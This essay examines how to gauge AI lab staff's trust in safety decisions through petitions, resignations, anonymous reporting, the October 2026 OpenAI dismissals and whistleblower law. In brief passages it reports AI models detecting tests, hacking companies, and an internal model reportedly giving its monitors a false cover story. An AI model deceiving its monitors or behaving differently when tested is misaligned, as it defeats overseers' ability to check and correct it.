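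The request also suits an executive who would like to slow down but fears losing to competitors. Employees who trust that executive completely have a good reason to sign, since government tools would let the company act on its leaders' caution, but so do employees who think the leaders will always choose speed and that only a government could stop them. Jacob Coxon and Amodei both signed, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic less than two months later.

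Anthropic has long recruited people who worry about AI risk, and its CEO signed. Both would raise the number of signatures even if every employee fully trusted the company, so Anthropic's 9.8% should not be read as three times as much distrust as OpenAI's 3.3%.

The personal comments on the website give a better idea of what the signers fear, though only 76 of the first 1,171 left one. Many describe a race that no company can leave on its own. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the expected acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worries that safeguards may not keep up with new models. On X, a Google DeepMind signer wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters. These are mostly doubts about whether anyone can make the technology safe under competitive pressure, rather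 than complaints about a particular boss, but the signers knew that their bosses could read them.

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closer to discussing safety decisions, asking for more transparency about training and about the models labs use internally. Wolfe also wanted democratic processes, rather than individual companies, to set the pace of development, but cited this as OpenAI's own position. Here, too, it is hard to find a disagreement between signer and employer.

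Meta is the most likely exception. On the day of the statement, its CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in the Wall Street Journal for faster American AI development. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed the statement and that Meta declined to comment on it. Meta employees who signed took a different public position from their CEO's, but the disagreement was about government policy, and a signer could still think that Meta tests its models properly.

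### Objections to the statement

Zuckerberg's main concern was who would control AI. He thought superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, should not be "restricted to a few institutions", according to Semafor. In Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), his proposed safeguard is to make it widely available. According to Quartz (2026), he thought the benefits of broad distribution outweighed the risks "by quite a margin" and found the current debate too pessimistic. He seems to have been responding to that pessimism in general, including warnings about jobs, rather than to the statement in particular.

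The argument still applies to the statement, because whoever operated the tools for slowing AI could use them to keep rivals out. When Zuckerberg made a similar case in August, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought that it or anyone else could control something more powerful (Fortune, 2026). Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power carries more weight if developers can control the systems they would be distributing, because wide access to systems they can't control would multiply the danger.

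Axios also noted that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, and cited the fear that a slowdown by American labs alone would give China the lead. The signers had anticipated this concern by asking for an international effort, but they said less about whether China would join or how anyone would verify its compliance.

Some of the doubts came from signers. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed, reasoning that a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. The signature total does not distinguish Sawyer's position from that of Gao, who wants to slow the race down.

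Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, thought the wording was too soft. He objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because a signer could take it to mean the end of humanity while a casual reader could take it to mean the latest security breach. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. The vague wording probably helped the campaign, but it also means that outsiders can learn less from each signature about what the signer believes.

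### How to read a signature count

An earlier, blunter statement drew far fewer lab employees, which shows how much the wording matters. In October 2025, a coalition of public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, as CBS News reported in *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*. The next month, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) listed signatures from six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, and none from those companies' leadership. By Trask's count, the July 2026 statement had about 70 times as many signers from the same three companies on its first day.

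The 70-fold increase in signatories over nine months doesn't show that concern inside the labs grew by the same amount. The later request was milder, the leaders had joined in, the organizers had approached lab staff directly, and the Hugging Face breach had just happened. The two counts alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

If the identity checks were sound, at least 1,134 people at AI companies were willing to sign the July request by the end of its first day, 867 of them publicly and 267 anonymously. The names also show who supports the request. For example, OpenAI's head of safety thinks the world should prepare a way to slow AI development, which would be worth knowing even if only ten people had signed.

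A letter doesn't show what the employees who didn't sign it think. If they are treated like people who didn't answer a survey, the share of staff who agree with the letter could be anywhere from the share who signed to 100%. By Trask's figures, between 3.3% and 100% of OpenAI's staff agreed with the July statement. For the 2023 letter the range is 96% to 100%, but it covers only the share of employees who would sign under those conditions. If some people signed against their own judgment, the share who actually agreed could be below 96%.

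An employee who agrees with a letter does not necessarily distrust their lab, and readers can easily misread the number of signatures. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 300 distrust the leaders. If 10% of those 300 signed a statement about AI risk and 5% of the other 700 did, the statement would get 30 signatures from people who distrust the leaders and 35 from people who trust them. Most of the signers would trust the leaders, even though distrust made people twice as likely to sign.

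The share of signers who stay anonymous may be a better clue to whether employees feel safe speaking up. It was just under a quarter for the July statement, which lab leaders had signed. In February 2026, more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic in a dispute with the US defense secretary. Engadget reported that about half withheld their names, although all were verified as current employees. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter did so anonymously. The letters differ too much for a strict comparison, but an organizer could publish the anonymous share for each company at no risk to the signers.

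## Resignations over safety and accounts from unnamed employees

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, six months after the fight over Altman. He had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, who had announced his own departure a couple of days earlier. Leike explained on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He added that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities.

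OpenAI had publicly promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but Lawfare quotes Leike as saying that in recent months the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised amount. OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as both its leaders had left. How much computing power to give safety research is a safety decision, so Leike's complaint shows that he had lost trust in the decisions of OpenAI's leaders. He doesn't seem to have given up on safety work itself, because he later joined Anthropic.

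Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left a month earlier because he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership", according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a blog post about the company's recent history. That August, he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16. His is the only estimate of how many had left.

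Kokotajlo's estimate has weaknesses, since he made it four months after leaving and decided who counted as working on long-term risks. But the group lost a much larger share of its people than the rest of the company did. About 5% of the first 505 signers of the 2023 letter supporting Altman had left ten months later. At that rate, a group of 30 would have lost one or two people instead of about 14. The signers were probably more attached to OpenAI than average, so normal turnover may have been higher, but even four times their rate would have meant six departures.

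The high rate doesn't show why people left. When a company dissolves a team, its members have a reason to look for other jobs even if their trust in the leadership hasn't changed. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024 saying that his research would be "more impactful externally", which needn't involve distrust. Altman later explained the departures to the New Yorker by saying that his "vibes" didn't suit much of the traditional work on AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* treats this as an admission of a long-running rift. His explanation is compatible with distrust, but also with a disagreement about which risks deserve attention.

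### Jacob Coxon's charge against both labs

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on September 8, 2026. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He said he was leaving the industry.

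Coxon thought the two companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure on the labs, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not accuse either company of faking it. He said researchers see the dangers clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop AI this powerful.

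The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Five days after the announcement, the blogger paddo reported 169 million views in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had received. Public interest in such warnings had grown considerably since 2024, but view counts don't measure how many of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him.

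Coxon gave up his unvested equity after only four months at Anthropic and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but it seems unlikely that he hoped to profit from damaging Anthropic, since he made the same accusation against both companies.

The four months matter mainly because they gave Coxon little time to watch Anthropic make safety decisions. He was also in a poor position to do so. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) describes him as a former safety researcher, but he worked on pretraining, and people in that role mostly see how quickly models improve. They don't necessarily see the test results that go to executives, or what the executives do with them.

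Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He gave skipping steps in the oversight process as an example. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. His charge of irresponsibility was therefore mostly a prediction. The charge could be true even if Anthropic had followed its own rules every time, because entering the race could itself have been irresponsible.

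### What Coxon's colleagues and CEO conceded

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that such a plan was not clearly on track.

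Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also wrote of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. On September 12, he called on AI companies to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported, and Altman backed a voluntary slowdown. Amodei warned that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. But he did not propose that Anthropic stop building models.

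Coxon complained about the race, not about being silenced, so of the three kinds of trust, his case has the least to do with trust in speaking up. Hubinger's candor is only weak evidence that junior employees could speak up safely, because he is senior and was agreeing with the CEO.

Coxon clearly had little confidence that the technology can be made safe. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to predict from tests how they will behave in real use.

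It is less clear whether he distrusted the leaders. Coxon called the companies irresponsible but didn't name a bad decision at Anthropic, and he expected competition to make even a careful company less careful. His argument would have been almost the same if the board had replaced Amodei with someone more cautious. He had lost trust in the decisions that leaders would make in a race, but that doesn't mean he thought these leaders were careless or greedy.

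His objection to private companies deciding alone doesn't fit any of the three kinds. An employee could fully trust the executives and still think they have no right to take such a risk on everyone else's behalf. A survey with questions only about trust would miss this objection, and a lab could not answer it by making better decisions.

Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed, though they described the danger in similar terms. paddo concludes that the disagreement "was never about the facts". People who stay can argue that if a worried developer stops, the lead passes to a less worried one. People who leave can reply that every lab can say this about every other lab, so the argument keeps all of them racing. The two sides disagree about whether a careful lab reduces the danger by more than it adds to it by speeding up the race. A resignation shows how one person answered that question, but counting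 resignations as a measure of worry would leave out Hubinger, who was about as worried as Coxon.

Amodei's reply also makes it harder to interpret Anthropic employees' public support for Coxon. An employee who wrote that Coxon was right could want all the labs to slow down together, as the CEO does, or could want Anthropic to stop on its own and so disagree with him about a major safety decision.

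### Departures for METR

Two other researchers, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, left for METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. Someone who thinks labs shouldn't assess their own work might well make this move, but so might someone who trusts their old employer and wants to test models from several companies, or who simply prefers the job.

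Where people go after resigning is still a useful clue to what they distrust. Leike moved to a competitor, which suggests that he distrusted OpenAI specifically. Coxon had already made the same move before he gave up on the industry, so changing companies had not been enough for him. A move to METR is more ambiguous, because METR's work depends partly on the labs' cooperation. It suggests some faith that outside testing can influence labs' decisions, and an employee who thought those decisions could not be improved would probably lack that faith.

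Some people who resign don't mean to start a public argument. Mrinank Sharma posted a resignation letter before leaving Anthropic in February 2026, and wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that the aim had been to say goodbye honestly and that the attention came as a surprise. News coverage can present a personal letter as a judgment on the company, so a list of safety resignations compiled from headlines will include some that were only partly about safety.

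### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is much easier to interpret because he explained it in an essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Unlike Coxon, he had worked close to release decisions for years.

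Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when it finds them. He accepted that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but argued that the method makes periodic failures inevitable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his view that the stakes of those failures grow as the technology becomes more capable. At some level of capability, a single failure could be too large for the company and everyone else to survive and learn from, and Robinson thought it was time to change methods before reaching that point.

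He cited OpenAI's own incidents. The fullest paraphrase of his essay, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, says OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face breach, but they soon failed again. A monitor raised the alarm, but nothing shut the model down automatically. An industry that planned for human error would not rely on someone noticing an alarm in time, and here it took two and a half hours for someone to stop the training run by hand.

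Robinson wanted labs to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". With redundancy, a second safeguard is meant to catch one person's mistake before it causes a disaster. Robinson also wanted scientists to work out, before any lab builds a much stronger model, how to ensure that a model makes safe choices when nobody is watching.

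According to the Chinese paraphrase, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing reactor meltdowns. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He thought staff were too rushed to consider major changes, and concluded that pressure for safety would have to come from outside. If he is right, employees may achieve little by speaking up, even when managers encourage it, because nobody has time to act on suggestions that would change how the company works.

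Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hardworking, and said they tried to make good choices. He distrusted the way the company makes decisions. This is still distrust of its leaders, since they set the pace and choose whom to hire, but replacing an executive would not satisfy him unless the new one slowed the launches.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that the company was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. That same week, OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests.

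The canceled launch is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a release for safety. It is a weaker answer to Robinson, because the incidents he cited happened during training and testing, before any launch. The new monitoring is more relevant because it could become one of the layers he asked for, though a company that adds a layer after each incident is still improving by trial and error.

There is also a case for OpenAI's method, because AI developers often discover what a model can do only by running it, while nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave in conditions they have never tried. Careful planning can't cover dangers that no one has thought of, and the nuclear and aviation industries learned a great deal from accidents. These points support continuing to experiment with models whose failures would be small, but they don't justify using the same method on a model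 whose failure could be enormous. So far, OpenAI has not published a way to tell in advance which kind of model it has.

On September 10, less than a month before the essay appeared, Robinson was advertising on X for an editor to work on safety transparency at OpenAI. Anyone judging staff confidence from public behavior at that point would probably have counted him as content. The essay came out two days after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, but he must have written at least most of it earlier, so the dismissals are unlikely to have been his main reason for leaving.

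### What two dozen unnamed sources can establish

Mills wrote in Axios on November 24, 2026, that "many" employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their companies can safely release the strongest internal models. The claim is based on accounts from "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates".

A source can be familiar with a debate without having taken a side. A source who says that many employees are worried is giving an impression of other people's opinions, which depends on whom the source works with. A safety researcher on an alarmed team might honestly say "many", while a salesperson in the same building might never have heard anyone raise the subject.

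LinkedIn listed about 16,000 people at the two companies in July. If the report had 25 sources, all current employees who held the view, they would make up 0.16% of the staff. If only 1% of employees held the view, that would still be 160 people, more than enough for a reporter to find 25. Readers therefore can't tell from the report whether 1% or 60% of the staff agreed.

The same sources are much better evidence about events. A few people who saw the records could establish whether an internal model gave its monitors a false "cover story", if their accounts agreed. The report has more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely to come from one angry employee or a single team. It is strong evidence that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Anthropic had gone public five days earlier, so any of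 its employees who spoke to Axios risked lowering the value of their own shares, which is a reason to think they meant what they said.

Fewer people seem to have said that executives are out of touch. Mills attributes the view that executives no longer grasp the severity of the risks to "multiple" employees of frontier AI companies, without saying how many or which companies. This differs from the fear that executives will choose profit over safety. Better reporting from safety teams might help an executive who lacks information, but if an executive understands the danger and releases the model anyway, a board or regulator needs the power to stop the release.

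The first complaint doesn't fit Amodei well, since he had publicly warned two months earlier that rogue agents might take over the internet. The employees may have had other executives in mind, or they may have meant that a leader can write vividly about catastrophe and still not understand why a particular test result should delay next month's launch. The two explanations call for different responses, and the anonymous remark is too vague to choose between them.

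OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and also cited delays in pretraining a recent model, which had allowed more time for security. The delays are the most useful part of either reply, because employees know whether they happened and whether security was the real reason.

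In the statements Mills quotes, neither company disputed that many of its employees hold this view. That may mean little, since press offices have good reason not to argue with their own staff in public. But if either lab had a recent survey showing high trust in its safety decisions, this would have been an obvious time to cite it.

Reporters could make such claims more informative without exposing anyone by stating how many sources were current employees of each company, how many were describing their own view, and how many of the people they approached disagreed. A phrase such as "nineteen current employees, of whom 15 said they personally held this view" would still not give the share of the workforce that holds it, but it would separate what people believe from what they think their colleagues believe.

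### Turning departures into an indicator

A lab knows who has left, so counts of departures avoid the nonresponse that weakens surveys. But outsiders hear mainly about people who announce their reasons or are already well known. To use departures as a measure of trust, a lab would need to publish the departure rate for each group of teams, compare it with normal turnover and find out why people left.

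A team's departure rate is the number of people who left during a period divided by the average number who worked there. Small teams' rates vary a lot by chance. The table shows how likely a team is to lose at least 30% of its members in a year by chance alone, assuming that 15% of the lab's employees leave in a normal year, each independently of the others.

| Team size | Departures | Chance in a normal year |
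|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more | 18% |
| 30 | 9 or more | 3% |
| 100 | 30 or more | 0.01% |

A lab with 20 teams of ten people would see three or four such losses every year, and probably more, because people follow friends and managers who leave. Combining small safety teams into one group therefore makes sense, and it also makes individuals harder to identify. By this standard, OpenAI's loss of 14 out of 30 people in 2024 was far outside the normal range, while the resignation of one researcher, however famous, is well within it.

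Departure figures should track people rather than teams, because no one can calculate a departure rate for a team that no longer exists. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024, and in February 2026 it confirmed that it had disbanded the successor team, Mission Alignment, after 16 months. A lab could instead report how many of the people doing safety work on January 1 were still doing it at the end of the year. That would also show moves from safety research to product teams, which a count of resignations misses.

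Normal turnover is hard to define at companies growing this quickly. Departures bunch together after vesting dates, since few people are willing to leave two months early, as Coxon did. Employees of a newly listed company often have to wait months before they can sell their shares, so departures from Anthropic may well rise in 2027 whatever its staff think of its safety decisions. Competitors also hire people away. At least seven researchers left OpenAI for Meta's superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025*, and distrust of OpenAI's safety decisions is unlikely to be why they chose Meta.

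Comparing safety staff with other technical staff at the same lab removes much of this distortion, because both groups face similar vesting dates and the same share price. If 25% of each group leaves, the cause is probably something that affects the whole company. If only 10% of the other staff leave, possible explanations for the gap include distrust and a burst of hiring by METR or a rival lab. But the comparison would miss people like Coxon, who left a capabilities team over safety, so a lab also needs to ask people why they are leaving.

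Exit interviews could do that if the questions separated the kinds of trust. An interviewer could ask whether a particular safety decision had contributed to the departure, whether the employee had raised a concern and what happened next, and whether they thought any lab could control the models it was about to build. Leike, Coxon and Robinson would have given different answers. The interviewer could also ask what would have persuaded the person to stay, because someone who would have stayed for a larger computing budget left over a different problem than someone who would have left regardless.

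Departing employees who need a reference or still hold shares have good reason to tell the personnel department that they just wanted a change. An outside interviewer who promised to report only totals would probably learn more, especially from a second interview six months later. Labs may already hold exit interviews, but none appears to have published what its departing safety staff said.

Interviews with people who leave would still need a comparison with people who stay. If 40% of both groups distrusted the leadership, distrust would not explain the departures, and the departure rate could stay flat while trust collapsed. The rate can also be low after a large exodus because the employees most likely to object have already left. To find out which of these had happened, a lab would have to ask its current employees the same questions, and they have more to lose by answering.

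## Dismissals, contracts and other reasons employees stay silent

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases. A week later, the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, and most OpenAI employees probably can't either.

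### The company's grounds

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the three were first accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI's own statement, quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), said more vaguely that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company later claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not disclose them. It also told Huo that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator.

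More specific claims reached the press later in October. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, were set to disappear in the messaging app Signal. An employer investigating a leak would naturally find this suspicious, but many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and it may also have erased messages that would have cleared the three.

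OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks. Police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, and a stolen model design could help a competitor or a foreign government.

### The researchers' denial

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory groups. In it, they answered the accusations they had heard about.

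- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face breach. He says he tried to follow the company's policies while it was still writing them. He also says that managers told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, without giving an example.
- Balesni was working with other companies on an agreement to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehavior. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
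- Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
- All three deny leaking a story to The Information about a new model design that might be harder to monitor. They say the story damaged their own work. They had also heard rumors about a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised this with them.

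OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations to keep outside auditors inside the company, keep models monitorable and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. It also gave Huo an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

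### What remains in dispute

| Question | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Did they give outsiders confidential information? | They mishandled sensitive information more than once | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Were the rules clear? | They broke "clear policies" | OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation |
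| Did OpenAI dismiss Korbak for talking to METR? | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Managers gave him no other reason |
| Did OpenAI punish them for speaking up? | No | Yes, and the stated reasons were pretexts |

Both sides could be sincere about the first two questions. Someone who works with outside auditors every day may break a written rule while doing what everyone on the team does. The last question is harder to settle because it concerns motive, and a company can have a valid reason to dismiss someone it also finds inconvenient.

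Wang's account is the easiest to check. A request to the IT department and a message to an executive both leave dated records, and OpenAI could use them to confirm or refute the account without revealing anything about its models. Board members could help check Balesni's account by saying whether they knew about his work. The contents of the Signal chats may be lost.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on October 29 and asked for answers by November 13. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. That question matters more for judging the climate inside the company.

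### Whether colleagues became afraid

The evidence that fear spread comes mainly from the three researchers, who no longer worked there and had an interest in describing the damage as widespread. Korbak and colleagues don't say how many people they had heard from. But an employee who was afraid would be unlikely to confirm it to a reporter.

Their explanation of the fear is plausible even if OpenAI acted properly. They argue that if normal conduct can suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". An unclear rule can deter more people than a strict one, because cautious employees avoid anything that might break it. An engineer who knows that sending test results to METR requires a manager's written approval can ask for it, but one who knows only that METR's main contact lost his job may stop answering METR's emails.

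OpenAI may have had legal or ethical reasons for keeping personnel matters private. But the secrecy makes it hard for other staff to tell a justified dismissal from a retaliatory one. According to Wang, the lesson for colleagues was that "you could be next, without being told why".

There is evidence that OpenAI's employees have been willing to argue with their bosses. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe how staff got Greg Brockman to give way in a dispute over a political donation. Semafor published the story on October 2, a day after news of the dismissals broke, but the account begins on June 1, four months before the dismissals. It supports the researchers' statement that OpenAI used to have an open culture, but provides little evidence about what happened to that culture in October or whether people were afraid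 by then.

Arguing about a donation is also safer than raising a safety concern. Employees can object to it together and without using confidential information. Someone who thinks a model failed a test often has to discuss the test results, and may be one of only five people who have seen them. So a lab could tolerate political arguments while its safety testers kept quiet.

Other dismissals had already given OpenAI's staff reasons for caution. In 2024 the company dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The technology news site Silicon UK noted at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Early in 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false",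 according to the radio station KFGO. Colleagues cannot easily rule out that such a dismissal was retaliation, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that hardly anyone could prove it was.

### Contracts and unvested shares

According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, until 2024 departing OpenAI employees could keep their vested equity only if they agreed never to criticize the company, even if they relied only on public facts. According to an online post cited by AIWI, the terms had bound more than 500 former employees, and only five had publicly confirmed being released from them.

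Some insiders also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, in July 2024, alleging that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements required staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied this. Five lawmakers led by Senator Brian Schatz then asked Altman about the agreements, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. By August, Altman was saying that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the power to cancel vested equity, according to a report on the financial site CapEdge.

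This removed the harshest penalty for speaking after leaving, though LawAI points out that the law allowing such contracts has not changed. It did not protect unvested shares, which employees normally lose if they are dismissed. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them at any time without showing good cause.

As a rough example, suppose an employee has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks that raising a concern carries a 2% risk of dismissal. The expected loss is $60,000. If a controversial dismissal leads the employee to put the risk at 10%, the expected loss rises to $300,000, although no contract has changed. The employee alone bears this loss, but everyone benefits from a safer decision. Fear of losing equity was one of the main reasons for silence in the Movchan poll.

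### Doubts about internal channels

Current and former insiders interviewed by AIWI in 2025 often did not know, understand or trust their company's system for reporting concerns. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked, since asking might suggest an intention to use it. Another did not expect to be fired for reporting a concern but did expect "subtle, indirect consequences". These might include a missed promotion or exclusion from meetings where decisions are made. AIWI probably hears more from people with complaints, so the interviews explain why some employees avoid these systems but do not show how many do.

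Part of the doubt concerns who receives the reports. According to Transformer's late-2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and Anthropic was preparing to publish its own. Google's parent company and Meta did not tell Transformer whether they would publish theirs. An unnamed AI company sent AIWI a legal demand to stop campaigning for companies to publish their policies.

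Anonymity protects employees less than it seems to. AIWI reports that in February 2026 OpenAI's security team had a version of ChatGPT that could search employees' Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and work out who had seen the information. A company has a legitimate interest in finding someone who sells its secrets, but an employee with a safety concern can't be sure the tool will be used only for that. The reported phone checks in October would have added to this worry.

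### What the law protects

| Rule | Status | Whom it protects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | In force | Employees who report a violation of any law, internally or to the government | Dangers that break no law |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff who handle the risk of serious incidents | Most other employees, and dangers below a very high threshold |
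| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force, and due to cover the AI Act from August 2026 | People who report breaches of EU law | Dangers that break no EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Still a proposal in August 2026 | Would protect AI workers nationwide | Not yet law |

The California code is the most important of these because most frontier labs have their headquarters in the state. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This makes retaliation easier to prove than Sayidali and colleagues suggest, though a company still has a strong defense if it can point to a rule on handling information that the employee broke.

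The larger problem is that many of the worst AI risks may involve no crime. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model despite knowing that users can get it to help make biological weapons. If no rule forbids the release, the general statute doesn't protect an employee who warns the government about it.

SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act's rules. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. LawAI criticized an earlier draft, which set the threshold at 100 people, because an employee could know of a grave danger that was too small or of the wrong type to count. Its example was a model that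 gives terrorists expert advice on conventional explosives. Illinois protects employees who in good faith report any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but few frontier researchers work there.

Neither California law would have helped much with the conversations at the center of the October case, because both protect reports to the authorities or within the company, not disclosures to outside groups like METR and Redwood. The three could still argue that OpenAI had actually punished them for concerns they raised internally. Federal trade secret law is also narrow. It gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to a researcher who shows the same document to an independent safety expert.

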